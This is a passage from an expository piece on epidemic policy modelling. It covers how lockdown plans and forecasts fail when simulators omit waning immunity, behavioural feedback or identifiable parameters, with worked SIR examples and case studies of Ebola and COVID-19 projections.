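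The proof also assumes a cost proportional to the restrictions, an unlimited time horizon and people who respond to the current state of the epidemic without delay. Alutto and colleagues use a counterexample to show that the conditions on behavior matter too. In it, the transmission rate is (1 − 0.7x)y, so more infections make each infectious person more contagious. Filling the box then costs 47.7 with a ceiling of 11% and 51.4 with a ceiling of 15.4%. But a government with the higher ceiling could use the plan for the lower one, so filling the higher box cannot be optimal. The higher ceiling shortens the restrictions but makes them so much stricter that the total cost rises.

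### When immunity wears off

Filling the box ends because people who have recovered stay immune. Miclo and colleagues state this as an important assumption, and the model of Alutto and colleagues has it as well. Suppose instead that immune people become susceptible again at a rate ω per day, so that immunity lasts 1/ω days on average. While infections stay at the ceiling, the susceptible share changes according to

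dx/dt = −γȳ + ω(1 − x − ȳ)

New infections still remove γȳ of the population from the susceptible group each day. The new term adds back the fraction ω of immune people who become susceptible again each day. The immune share is 1 − x − ȳ, because everyone who is neither susceptible nor infectious is immune.

Left to itself, x would approach the level at which the two terms cancel:

x* = 1 − ȳ − γȳ/ω

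The government can lift the restrictions when x reaches 1/R0. Solving the equation from the starting value x₁ = 0.9235 gives the number of days this takes:

T = (1/ω) × ln[(x₁ − x*) / (1/R0 − x*)]

If x* is above 1/R0, the susceptible share never falls low enough for the restrictions to end. In the running example, this happens when immunity lasts less than about 173 days.

| Average duration of immunity | Days of restrictions | New infections in that time, per 100 people |
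|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 165 | 59 |
| 365 days | 226 | 81 |
| 200 days | 390 | 139 |
| Under 173 days | No end | No limit |

The last column passes 100 because people catch the disease more than once. A disease with waning immunity settles at a constant level. In the running case, that level is 2.5% of the population infectious if immunity lasts a year and 4.4% if it lasts 200 days. The limit is 173 days because the level then equals the 5% ceiling. If immunity is shorter than that, hospitals would stay over capacity without restrictions. If it lasts 150 days, the susceptible share stays at 41%, and the government has to keep transmission 20% below normal indefinitely.

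This is an example of model exploitation simple enough to check by hand. The policy performs well in the SIR model because it relies on infections to make its end date possible, and in that model each infection permanently reduces the number of people who can catch the disease. A policy that kept infections low would depend far less on that assumption.

The mistake would also be hard to notice in time. In the first weeks after infections reach the ceiling, few people have recovered and hardly any have lost their immunity, so the restrictions are nearly the same under both models. After 30 days, about 82.3% of people are susceptible if immunity lasts a year, compared with 81.6% if it is permanent. By the time the difference is clear, more than half the population may have been infected.

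### Four days of work, ten days of lockdown

A careful modeler would probably question the crude assumption of permanent immunity, but a policy can also rely on a finer detail of the disease. *Cyclic exit strategies to suppress COVID-19 and allow economic activity* (Karin, Bar-On et al., 2020) proposed that countries leaving lockdown repeat a two-week cycle of four working days and ten days at home.

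Part of the benefit comes from people spending less time in contact with others. The rest comes from the latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which for COVID-19 averages about three days. Someone who catches the virus at work on Monday becomes infectious around Thursday, when the working days are ending, and is most infectious at home. Suppose a case would infect 2.0 people on average if everyone worked all the time and 0.6 under permanent lockdown. Weighting these by four working days and ten lockdown days gives an average of 1.0, at which the epidemic neither grows nor shrinks. When Karin and colleagues simulated the cycle with this timing included, the effective number was 0.94, and infections declined.

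That margin is narrow, and the size of the timing effect varies. If a case infects 2.5 people under working conditions, the cycle lowers the effective reproduction number from a plain average of 1.14 to 1.03, which is still above 1. If a case infects 1.5 people, the timing makes no visible difference, and both figures are 0.86. The simulations also assume an infectious period of four days. With the 14 days used in the running example, about half the people infected in one working spell would still be infectious when the next began, and the timing would help much less. People could also undo the benefit by concentrating their socializing in the four working days.

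Karin and colleagues reported that the four-day cycle worked for a range of parameters and in several kinds of model. More importantly, they let governments adjust the number of working days as cases changed, instead of relying on the calculated number. A country could begin with one working day per cycle and add more as long as cases kept falling, or remove days if cases rose. An error in the assumed latent period would then cause a few weeks of slow growth, starting from a low number of infections. Filling the box can't be tested as safely, because it begins by letting infections rise to the limit of what hospitals can handle.

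### Strong, early and sustained control

Morris and colleagues concluded that governments should not attempt the optimal lockdown they had derived. They recommended measures that are strong, early and, if possible, sustained, and showed that even a weak sustained measure makes a mistimed lockdown less harmful.

Their example is a 25% cut in transmission that lasts for the whole epidemic. In the running case, this lowers R0 from 3 to 2.25 and the peak from 30% to 19.5%. Even without a lockdown, that peak is lower than the 23.5% that results from starting the optimal lockdown a week late. Adding 28 days of complete suppression lowers the peak further, to 10.5% if it starts on time, 13.7% if it starts a week early and 14.6% if it starts a week late. A week's delay now raises the peak by 4 percentage points instead of more than 9, because early infections grow by a factor of 1.9 a week instead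 of 2.7.

The drawback is that people have to live with the measure for much longer. Miclo and colleagues make cost proportional to the cut in transmission, so 200 days of a 25% cut cost as much as 50 days of complete lockdown. This probably overstates the cost of mild measures, because a government can start with the least disruptive ones, such as masks and better hygiene. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (Müller, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses a daily cost of M/(1 − M), where M is the fraction of transmission that the measures prevent. A 25% cut then costs 0.33 a day, a 50% cut costs 1, and the cost grows without limit as transmission approaches zero.

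Strong control, which stops an epidemic from growing when almost everyone is susceptible, requires a government to prevent a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of transmission. That fraction is half when R0 is 2 and two-thirds when it is 3, so the daily cost under this formula doubles from 1 to 2. Few people become infected and gain immunity, so the government can't relax the restrictions. Measured in days of complete lockdown, after 105 days the cost of a two-thirds cut exceeds the total cost of filling the box, and over a year it reaches 243.

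Müller and colleagues searched for the policy with the lowest combined cost of infections and restrictions in a model with waning immunity and no time limit. For a disease with constant R0, the best policy was usually to do nothing below a certain severity and to hold the reproduction number at 1 permanently above it. This depends on the assumed costs, and intermediate policies can be best if, for instance, the harm from infections grows faster than their number. Delay did much less damage than in the work of Morris and colleagues. Waiting a week before acting raised the number of people infected by 7.6%, from 5.16% to 5.55% of the population, and the total cost by 1.2%. The comparison is not quite fair, because only one person in 10,000 was infectious at the start. But the government in this model could also respond to a late start with stricter measures and keep them as long as necessary,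 which a government limited to a single 28-day lockdown can't do.

Sustained control can eliminate a virus locally, a benefit that none of these calculations include. In the SIR equations, the infectious share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so any lockdown that ends too early leads to another epidemic, and a search within the model cannot find a policy that achieves elimination. In a real population, the number of infectious people can reach zero, and then the restrictions can end. Miclo and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes this possibility, but they doubt that it matters because finding every case is hard and travelers would bring the virus back. A year later, Morris and colleagues cited Vietnam, Taiwan and New Zealand as places that had successfully pursued local elimination and then suppressed new introductions.

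When a disease can't be eliminated, the value of sustained control depends on whether vaccines, better treatments or other measures arrive while it lasts. In simulations by Müller and colleagues, a vaccination campaign with a vaccine that halved transmission cut the total cost by 65%, and a good enough vaccine made other measures unnecessary. Di Lauro and colleagues likewise favor early action when better treatments or other measures are on the way, and saving a one-time lockdown for later when they are not. They also warn against deciding too quickly that a measure can't last, since people may tolerate far more once they know how deadly a disease is.

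## How people's responses change the epidemic and the value of a policy

Most of the calculations so far leave out voluntary caution. When people hear that others are falling ill, they cancel dinners and keep their children at home, even without orders. According to Quanta Magazine, Americans began distancing in early 2020 long before their governors issued stay-at-home orders. When cases fall, people go out again. Behavioral feedback means that people change their contacts in response to the epidemic or to a policy, and those changes then alter the epidemic. A simulator that omits it has a structural error that can distort the estimated value of almost any policy.

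### A loop that holds infections down

More cases make people feel at greater risk, so they reduce their contacts, and fewer contacts lead to fewer cases. A simple way to add this loop to the SIR model is to replace the transmission rate β with

β/(1 + a·y)

Here y is the infectious share of the population and a measures how strongly people respond to it. If a is zero, nobody responds and the model is the ordinary one. The running case uses a = 200, a value chosen for illustration. Transmission then halves when 0.5% of the population is infectious, because it is divided by 1 + 200 × 0.005 = 2.

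Each case now infects R0 × S/(1 + a·y) other people. Infections stop growing when that number reaches 1. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and infections level off at

y = (R0 − 1)/a

For R0 = 3 this is 2/200, or 1% of the population, compared with a peak of 30% when nobody responds.

The formula approximates only the early epidemic because it ignores immunity. When 1% of the population is infectious, about 2% of the population catches the disease each month, and the infectious share slowly falls as fewer people remain susceptible. With one initial infection per million people, the full equations give an infectious share that peaks at 0.92% after about five months and is still about 0.5% after two years.

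The formula also assumes that people know the current number of infections and react at once, but they hear about hospital admissions and deaths, which lag behind infections by weeks. At the early growth rate of 0.143 a day, infections multiply by more than seven in two weeks. If people react to two-week-old news, infections overshoot before behavior changes, and people then stay cautious for a while after the danger has passed. Such delays can produce a series of waves instead of a plateau.

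### What a simulator without feedback gets wrong

Suppose a ministry is considering a permanent rule that halves transmission, which lowers R0 from 3 to 1.5.

| | Peak without feedback | Early plateau with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30% | 1% |
| Rule that halves transmission | 6.3% | 0.25% |
| Reduction, in percentage points | 23.7 | 0.75 |

The simulator without feedback overstates the reduction in infections about thirtyfold because it overestimates how many would occur without the rule. It correctly predicts that the rule works, since the rule cuts infections by at least three-quarters in both columns. But to decide whether a rule's benefits justify its harm, a ministry also needs to know how many infections would occur without it.

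The simulator also overstates the cost of the rule. Without the rule, people facing a 1% infection level voluntarily cut transmission by two-thirds. With it, the law cuts transmission by half and people cut the remainder by a third, so the total reduction is still two-thirds. The rule mostly replaces caution that people would have chosen anyway, so an economist who compares restaurant business under the rule with that of a normal year will blame the rule for losses that would mostly have happened without it. Whether the ministry is too strict or too lenient depends on which of the two mistakes is larger.

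The error does less harm under some policies than others. Miclo and colleagues' policy, filling the box, restricts people only when infections reach a ceiling. If the ceiling were 5%, the restrictions would never begin in this example. The ministry would have planned for 165 days of restrictions and needed none, but it would have done no harm, because the policy depends on observed infections. In contrast, a lockdown scheduled months ahead for the date when infections reach 13.8% in the SIR model would close the country when at most 1% of people were infectious.

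So far the missing feedback has changed only a policy's score, but it can also change which policy wins. Suppose people respond to deaths instead of infections, and the ministry compares its rule with a new treatment that halves the risk of dying. Each infection now causes half as many deaths, so people respond half as strongly to a given number of infections (*a* falls from 200 to 100). Infections level off near 2% instead of 1%, and as many people die each day as before. The treatment saves lives only later, because immunity builds up sooner at the higher level of infection.

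The next table gives the reduction in deaths over the first two years, starting from one infection per million people.

| Policy | Simulator without feedback | With people responding to deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that halves transmission | 38% | 76% |
| Treatment that halves the risk of dying | 50% | 25% |

In the simulator without feedback, a search for the fewest deaths would pick the treatment, even though the rule prevents about three times as many deaths once people respond. This is model exploitation, since the treatment looks better only because the simulated people don't relax when the disease becomes less deadly. The treatment does let people live more normally, a benefit that a count of deaths leaves out.

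### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

Fitting the simulator to data doesn't solve the problem. A modeler might fit the ordinary SIR model to several weeks of the 1% plateau. Infections are steady, so the fitted reproduction number is about 1, and the fit is excellent. The modeler then halves that number to represent the rule and predicts that infections will halve every 19 days until the epidemic is over. But people relax as infections fall, so the decline stops at 0.25%.

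The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic models in 1976. A relationship estimated under one policy partly reflects how people behaved under that policy, so it may not hold under another. Lucas wanted economists to model people's decisions directly, using quantities that stay the same when the policy changes. In the running case, *a* could be such a quantity if the policy doesn't also change how much people trust the government or how tired they are of being careful. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) make the same point about epidemics in *SL-BiLEM*: statistical relationships learned from earlier data stop holding when a government announces a lockdown, which is when officials most need a reliable prediction.

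A forecast can change behavior even when the policy stays the same. Machine learning researchers have called this performative prediction since 2020. Suppose people read a published forecast of the peak and adjust their contacts for the whole epidemic, according to the same formula with a = 200. If the forecast is 30%, they cut transmission by a factor of 61 and there is no epidemic. If the forecast is no epidemic, they carry on as normal and the peak is 30%. The only forecast that comes true is a peak of about 0.8%. The 30% forecast is more useful even though it turns out to be wrong, because it prevents the epidemic.

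### Projections in which nobody responds

In September 2014 the CDC published a projection for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, fitted a model to cases reported up to late August and extended the trend. They projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases, if there were no additional interventions and no changes in community behavior. (Quanta Magazine's account mistakenly gives the projection as deaths.)

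Over two weeks the model was accurate. It predicted 2,618 cases in Liberia by September 9, and the country reported 2,407. The longer projection missed badly, as CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2015) shows:

| Total cases by December 27, 2014 | Projected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

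The projection was 28 times too high for Liberia and somewhat too low for Sierra Leone, so a planner could not have corrected it by scaling every figure down. A planner who used the projections to divide treatment beds between the two countries would have sent 97% of them to Liberia. By the end of December, Liberia had 100 to 150 new cases a week and Sierra Leone had about 500. This comparison isn't a perfect test, because extra beds in Liberia were among the reasons cases fell there.

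Meltzer and colleagues had warned that people might change their contacts with the sick or their burial practices, and that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months. They also wrote that the higher figures would become very unlikely as planned aid arrived. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues later defended the projection in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, describing it as a worst case that helped persuade governments to act. Ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015.

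The published projection cannot have started the decline in Liberia, because weekly cases there peaked in mid-September and the projection came out on September 26. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) credits treatment units, home care kits, safe burials and significant changes in behavior, but the case counts alone can't show how much each contributed. Meltzer and colleagues cite an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials together prevented about 9,100 cases between September 23 and October 31. That is more than Liberia's reported total for the year, so organized measures probably mattered a great deal.

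Other Ebola models had the same weakness. Chretien (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 papers and found 22 forecasts that assumed no response beyond the measures already in place, of which 18 were too high. Forecasts that held back growth, for example by letting transmission decay over time, had errors about 90% smaller. Such a decay term improves a forecast without explaining why growth slows, so a ministry can't use it to estimate how much further its own policy would slow the epidemic.

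The best-known projection of this kind came from *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which Imperial College London published on March 16, 2020. It included a scenario in which society did nothing in response to COVID-19. According to Quanta Magazine, this scenario projected up to half a million deaths in the United Kingdom and 2.2 million in the United States, and it helped convince governments to lock down. Critics later accused the team of sensationalism because British deaths were running below those figures. But the team had written in the same report that people were highly likely to change their behavior significantly even without government measures (Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team, 2020).

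James McCaw, an epidemiologist at the University of Melbourne, defended such scenarios to Quanta Magazine by saying that they didn't come true because they frightened people into acting. This is a good answer to the charge of a failed forecast, since nobody had offered the scenario as a forecast. Quanta Magazine gives another reason for publishing the scenario, which is that it provides a baseline for judging interventions. McCaw's answer doesn't settle whether that baseline is a good one. Subtracting the actual toll from half a million deaths would overstate the number of lives that lockdown saved, because some people would have stayed at home anyway. In the running case, voluntary caution accounts for nearly all of the drop from the 30% peak.

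British officials knew about this possibility. *Potential impact of behavioural and social interventions on a Covid-19 epidemic* (2020), a government paper that came out a week before *Report 9*, noted that changes in behavior could lower and slightly delay the peak without any government intervention. A lockdown should be compared with what people would have done without one, which nobody could observe in a country that locked down.

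### When people do less than the model assumes

A simulator predicts too many infections if it leaves out voluntary caution, and too few if it assumes that everyone will follow the rules indefinitely. Suppose people tire of the rule that halves transmission, so that it cuts transmission by only 25%. Infections then peak at 19.5% instead of 6.3% without feedback, and level off near 0.6% instead of 0.25% with it. People can also tire of voluntary caution. If this lowers a from 200 to 100, infections level off twice as high.

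A simulator can overestimate both how bad the epidemic would be without a rule and how well people would follow the rule. These errors don't cancel out, because each makes the rule look better than it is.

The University of Illinois ran into non-compliance when it reopened in autumn 2020. Two of its physicists, Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov, had led work on an agent-based model of the campus. It simulated students studying, eating and partying, and estimated how much virus a person gives off when talking through a mask or shouting in a crowded bar. The team allowed for wide ranges of uncertainty. The university planned to test every student twice a week, require masks and trace contacts, and the model's results suggested that this would be enough to teach in person without exponential spread.

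By September 3, about a week into the semester, nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the model had projected by Thanksgiving. The university suspended nonessential activities. Goldenfeld told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues didn't anticipate that students "would break the law." Some had gone to parties after testing positive and being told to isolate.

A little rule-breaking can make such a plan fail. Suppose each case would infect three people without testing, and prompt isolation prevents 70% of those infections. The reproduction number is then 0.9, and outbreaks die out. If one in ten students who test positive ignores the instruction to isolate, the plan prevents only 63% of infections, the reproduction number rises to 1.11, and outbreaks grow. The reproduction number would be even higher if the students who ignore the rules also go to the most parties.

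Goldenfeld answered critics by saying that the model was meant to test whether a set of measures could work, not to predict the number of cases on a particular day. That is a fair defense of the case counts, but the university had to decide whether to reopen, so it needed to know whether the plan would work with its actual students. The wide ranges of uncertainty didn't help, because they covered only the behavior the team had thought of. An algorithm searching for the best reopening plan in such a simulator would also tend to choose testing and isolation, because everyone in the simulator who tests positive stops meeting other people.

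### England's reopening in summer 2021

England's modelers knew that behavior would be decisive and tried to cover the possibilities with scenarios. The government planned to lift its remaining COVID-19 restrictions on June 21, 2021, the fourth step of its "roadmap". On June 9, SPI-M-O, the government's pandemic modeling advisory group, reported that all the models showed a large resurgence if that happened. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) adds that the wave could be considerably smaller or larger than earlier ones. The government delayed the step until July 19. Imperial College London's *England’s COVID-19 roadmap successful in balancing transmission and immunity* (2021) reports an estimate that reopening in June might have led to a peak of more than 3,400 hospital admissions a day, and that the delay cut this potential peak to about a third.

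For the July date, the University of Warwick's *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity Step 4.2* (2021) used seven patterns for how quickly people would give up their precautions. All seven produced a third wave. The slowest return to normal gave the smallest wave, peaking at 668 admissions a day (range 530 to 951). A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (2021) also found that behavior would be one of the most important influences on the size of the wave. On July 7, SPI-M-O advised that many scenarios peaked well below the level of January 2021, but that it couldn't rule out a wave as large or larger. It listed behavior among the "unknowable factors".

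None of the seven patterns matched what people did, though the slow return to normal came closest. According to *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, mixing rose suddenly during the European football championship and then fell just as suddenly in the "pingdemic", when the contact-tracing app sent a surge of alerts. That autumn, after most schools had gone back, SPI-M-O (2023) described the epidemic in England as apparently in equilibrium. Infections had stayed high for weeks, and hospital admissions of older people were rising only slowly from a low level.

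Behavioral feedback would produce an equilibrium of this kind, although vaccination and immunity from earlier infections also held the epidemic back. The pingdemic was a clear case of feedback, because more infections led to more alerts, which led people to mix less. The Warwick scenarios instead fixed in advance how behavior would change over time. In the worst of them, people gave up their precautions quickly and didn't become careful again as hospitals filled, the combination that feedback makes least likely.

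The scenarios were still partly useful, since they included the pattern closest to what happened. But they ranged from a modest wave to one as bad as January's, and the modelers had no reliable way to say which was more likely. Officials could use them to prepare hospitals, but not to judge whether July 19 was a safe date.

### Which models forecast well

The CDC collected COVID-19 forecasts from dozens of teams, so researchers could check whether models that represent behavior do better. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models. The forecasts covered U.S. states and territories and the country as a whole, and were made 1 to 20 weeks ahead.

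In forecasts up to a few weeks ahead, models that only fitted curves or learned patterns from data beat most transmission models. Beyond four or five weeks, the order reversed. The best group on average, at both short and long range, was transmission models that reset their estimates of current infections to match the latest data before each forecast. Rahmandad and colleagues also noticed that several of the more accurate models allowed for changes in policy or behavior.

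These were only correlations, so they built a simple SEIR model with the promising features and removed them one at a time. Its transmission rate follows almost the same formula as the running case, except that people respond to the death rate they perceive, which lags behind the true one. People can also become alarmed faster than they relax. The model did worse than most in the CDC's collection without this feedback, but was second best at forecasting more than five weeks ahead when it was included. Resetting the estimates helped for about eight weeks, and adding weather effects helped most at long range.

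One of the two best long-range models came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The institute had replaced the early curve-fitting that misled the White House with a model of transmission. In its "most likely" scenario, governments imposed restrictions when projected deaths passed 8 per million people a day. Rahmandad and colleagues couldn't confirm that any other model in the collection generated its own responses to the epidemic.

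They also found that many models did worse than a forecast that repeated the latest number of deaths. The reason may be that people become careful when infections grow and relax when infections shrink. This feedback keeps bringing the reproduction number back to about 1, so deaths change slowly. The result also shows why a simulator shouldn't be chosen by its forecasts. The constant forecast is often accurate, but it predicts the same number of deaths under every policy, so it's useless for choosing a policy.

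The model with feedback has a milder version of this problem. Its formula combines government orders and private caution in a single response to deaths. A ministry can therefore use it to predict what a country will probably do, but not what would happen if the ministry did something else.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the events, when they knew more about the pandemic than the teams who had forecast in real time. The epidemics in different states rose and fell together, so a model that got one national wave right by luck would score well in many states. The data end in spring 2021, before vaccines and the Delta variant had changed the course of the epidemic.

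### Newer models of behavior

Most models still leave out behavior, and few of those that include it have had their forecasts tested. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 studies of COVID-19 interventions, of which 38% tried to represent behavior. In another review, of studies whose models generate behavior internally, only a quarter of the studies compared forecasts with what happened.

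Hong and colleagues model people as choosing whether to keep their distance, with more doing so when the risk of infection makes it worthwhile. They estimated these incentives from hospital data for the first year of COVID-19 in four American states, then compared their forecasts with those of a seasonal SEIR model without behavior. In Texas, Arizona and California, their forecasts' typical error was 31% to 56% lower at 60 and 90 days, because the model without behavior predicted a rapid decline and missed the next wave.

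In Colorado, the model with behavior was slightly better at 60 days and slightly worse at 90. Seasonal changes in transmission were enough to produce another wave there, so behavior added little. In California, the model underestimated the later winter peak, possibly because different parts of the state had different rules while the model had one response for everybody. A model without behavior is also easier to beat than the best models in the CDC's collection would be.

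A model used to evaluate policies must still work after the rules change. Wang and colleagues separate the effect of government rules from the effects of news coverage and people's own compliance. They require compliance to rise with perceived risk and to change gradually, which keeps the model from learning implausible patterns of behavior. When a policy change made new data differ from the training data, their model's error grew by 53%, compared with 1,142% for neural networks. The model also did well in 27 experiments that tested whether it could recover what would have happened under a different policy. All 27 used artificial epidemics, because nobody can observe what a real population would have done under a policy it never had. They therefore can't show that real people respond the way the simulated ones do.

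How people learn about the risk can also affect whether an epidemic comes in waves. In *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model*, Kitson, Alexander and colleagues (2025) simulated 322 million Americans who could catch fear as well as the disease. When fear spread through personal contact alone, the epidemic had several waves only within a narrow range of parameter values. Repeated waves became common when newspapers and broadcasters could also spread fear and those who caught it reacted strongly.

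It is also unclear which numbers people respond to, and the comparison of the rule with the treatment shows why this matters. Ward, Deardon and Schmidt (2025), in *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections*, built a model that estimates how much of the public's alarm comes from reported cases and how much from deaths. They left out hospital admissions because cases, admissions and deaths rise and fall so closely together that the model couldn't separate their effects. The formula for people's response is uncertain too. Hong and colleagues point out that different descriptions of behavior can fit the same data about equally well and still imply different reproduction numbers. It is therefore useful to compare several behavioral models, as Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani do.

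## When different parameters fit the same data

Different formulas for behavior can fit the same epidemic data, and so can different parameter values in a single formula. Modelers usually adjust a simulator's parameters until its output matches the observed cases or deaths. When many sets of parameters fit equally well, modelers cannot use the data to choose among them, yet each set may predict a different result for an untried policy.

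A model's parameters are identifiable if data can determine them. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman (2025), in *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A model is structurally identifiable if perfect data, from an epidemic that follows the model exactly, would leave only one possible set of parameters. It is practically identifiable if the noisy, incomplete data available narrow the parameters down enough to be useful.

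A model fails the structural test if, for example, its transmission rate is the number of contacts a person has each day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. Ten contacts at 2% and four contacts at 5% both give a rate of 0.2 and produce identical epidemics, so we can't tell them apart with any amount of infection data. This is harmless for some decisions, since halving everyone's contacts halves transmission either way. But a limit of five contacts a day halves transmission in the first case and does nothing in the second.

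Massonis, Banga and Villaverde (2020), in *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected 36 model structures from the literature. They checked 255 versions, which differed in what officials could observe and which parameters could change over time. They warn that fitting a model whose parameters are not identifiable can lead to bad or even dangerous interventions, and they cite earlier researchers who attributed the wide variation in predictions of the Wuhan outbreak to this problem.

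### One growth rate, three epidemics

The SIR model passes the structural test if someone observes infections through the whole epidemic. In the early weeks, though, infections simply grow exponentially, and an exponential curve has only one rate to measure. That rate is r = γ(R0 − 1). If D is the average infectious period, 1/γ, this becomes

R0 = 1 + r × D

In the running case, infections grow at a rate of 0.143 a day. A ministry that knows this but not the infectious period can't calculate R0. The next table shows three possibilities, and what happens in each if a rule halves transmission while few people are immune.

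| Infectious period | R0 | R0 under the rule | Infections 60 days after the rule begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 | 1.5 | 8.5 times as many |
| 7 days | 2 | 1 | The same number |
| 5 days | 1.7 | 0.86 | About a fifth as many |

All three models fit the early cases perfectly because infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, and that difference is 0.143 in each model (0.214 − 0.071, 0.286 − 0.143 and 0.343 − 0.200). The rule halves the transmission rate but doesn't change the recovery rate, so the epidemic grows in the first model, stays level in the second and shrinks in the third. To stop growth, the ministry would have to cut transmission by 67%, 50% or 42%, respectively.

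If officials detect a constant fraction of infections, their counts grow at the same rate whatever that fraction is, so better testing would not show which parameters are correct.

An exposed stage adds another unknown. Sauer, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Identifiability of infection model parameters early in an epidemic*, give a formula for the SEIR model that can be written as

R0 = (1 + r × L)(1 + r × D)

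where L is the average time between catching the infection and becoming infectious. With the CDC's value of 3.6 days for L, the three infectious periods in the table imply an R0 of 4.5, 3.0 or 2.6. The SEIR model has three unknown parameters, and the early growth rate supplies only one equation. Two of the three therefore have to come from somewhere other than the case counts.

This matters much less for forecasting. Sauer and colleagues simulated 30 epidemics after changing the parameters at random by about 10%, and the results varied widely. When they instead made changes of a similar size to two parameters and chose the transmission rate to keep the early growth rate the same, the simulated epidemics stayed close to the original. A modeler with the wrong R0 and the right growth rate can forecast well as long as the policy stays the same, but those forecasts are little evidence of what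 a new policy would do.

### Information that comes after the decision

The ambiguity eases as people become immune, because growth then slows by an amount that depends on R0 and the infectious period separately. In the running case, it takes about nine weeks to go from one infection per million people to 1% of the population infectious. By then the growth rate has fallen from 0.143 to 0.140, 0.137 or 0.134 a day in the three models, differences too small to detect in real case counts. The difference is obvious by the time 10% of the population is infectious, when the epidemic with the five-day infectious period has reached its peak and the one with the 14-day period is still growing at 0.11 a day.

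Sauer and colleagues found the same pattern with fitting algorithms. They simulated 100 days of an SEIR epidemic without noise and tried to recover its three parameters from the infection curve. With data from days 50 to 100, which included the peak, more than 95% of 1,000 attempts came within 0.1% of the true values. With data from the first 50 days, the same method could not determine any of them, and neither could a Bayesian method, which estimates a probability for each possible set of parameters. When they added randomness to the simulation, the estimates from days 50 to 100 were more spread out but still centered on the true values.

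A government has to decide whether to close schools long before the peak, when its data constrain R0 least. Even a peak helps to estimate R0 only if immunity caused it. If infections level off at 1% because people have become careful, all three models can match the plateau too, if each is given a different strength of behavioral response.

### Good fits and contradictory advice

Mattamira and Prosper Feldman tested how this affects the evaluation of a policy. They took cumulative case counts for a population of 1,000 and found 100 pairs of transmission and recovery rates with which the SIR model fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated the same intervention with each pair, a 60% cut in transmission one week after the first observed case. The predicted fall in total cases ranged from slight to nearly 75%.

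The SIR model can produce such a range. If R0 is 3, a permanent 60% cut in transmission from the start lowers the share of people ever infected from 94% to 31%. If R0 is 8, the same cut lowers it only from nearly 100% to 95%, because each case still infects more than three others.

A common test for this problem can understate how uncertain the estimates are. Modelers take the curve from a fitted model, add a separate random error to each day's count, and refit the model many times to see how far the estimates spread. But in a real outbreak, a few extra infections in the first week shift the whole curve. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman simulated outbreaks among 1,000 people with a seven-day infectious period and an R0 of about 2.9. With daily errors of 10%, the common test produced regions that should have contained the true parameters 68% of the time but did so 5% of the time. When the test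 instead simulated every infection and recovery as a chance event, the regions contained the true parameters 74% of the time. The common test does better in large populations with fast transmission, where chance averages out.

A poor choice of parameters can also give a false picture of the present. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) fitted a model with nine groups to Italy's official counts of people who were isolating at home, in hospital, recovered or dead. They ran the fitting algorithm 500 times from different starting guesses and kept the 40 best results, all with a relative error of 1.4% or less. The 40 models matched the official counts closely but gave widely different numbers of undetected infected people. A ministry would need that number to decide between mass testing and more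 hospital beds. Gallo and colleagues concluded that using such a model to choose policies is questionable.

A more sophisticated fitting method didn't help. Gallo and colleagues tested fitting methods on artificial data, so they knew the true number of hidden infections. Ordinary fitting greatly overestimated that number, while a Bayesian method that began with no preference among parameter values greatly underestimated it.

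Gallo and colleagues also found settings where the data barely constrained the parameters but every well-fitting set agreed about the hidden infections, and others where the hidden infections were poorly determined even though the parameters were fairly well determined. Because parameter uncertainty alone doesn't show how uncertain a prediction is, they change the parameters in the direction that alters the observed curves least and see how far the unobserved quantity moves. In the running case, that means lengthening the infectious period while raising R0, which leaves next week's forecast almost unchanged but greatly changes the predicted effect of halving transmission.

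### Filling the gaps from outside

Modelers often deal with the problem by taking some parameters from other research. Tuncer, Timsina and colleagues (2022) did this in *Parameter identifiability and optimal control of an SARS-CoV-2 model* because their model was not structurally identifiable from American cases and deaths. A test with simulated noise suggested that the data might still not determine two of the remaining parameters. The team then calculated the best use of distancing and isolation. Controls that began early reduced infections by at least ten times as much as controls that began two weeks later, and infections rebounded if the controls ended too soon.

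The advantage of acting early probably doesn't depend on the fixed values. At the running case's growth rate, infections grow more than sevenfold in two weeks whichever infectious period is right. The exact schedule of controls is less certain because it depends on how much control is enough.

Fixing a parameter can also hide uncertainty. If a modeler sets the infectious period to seven days, the early data give an R0 close to 2, with a narrow margin of error that covers only the noise in the case counts. If the infectious period is really 14 days, R0 is 3, and no amount of early data will show the mistake.

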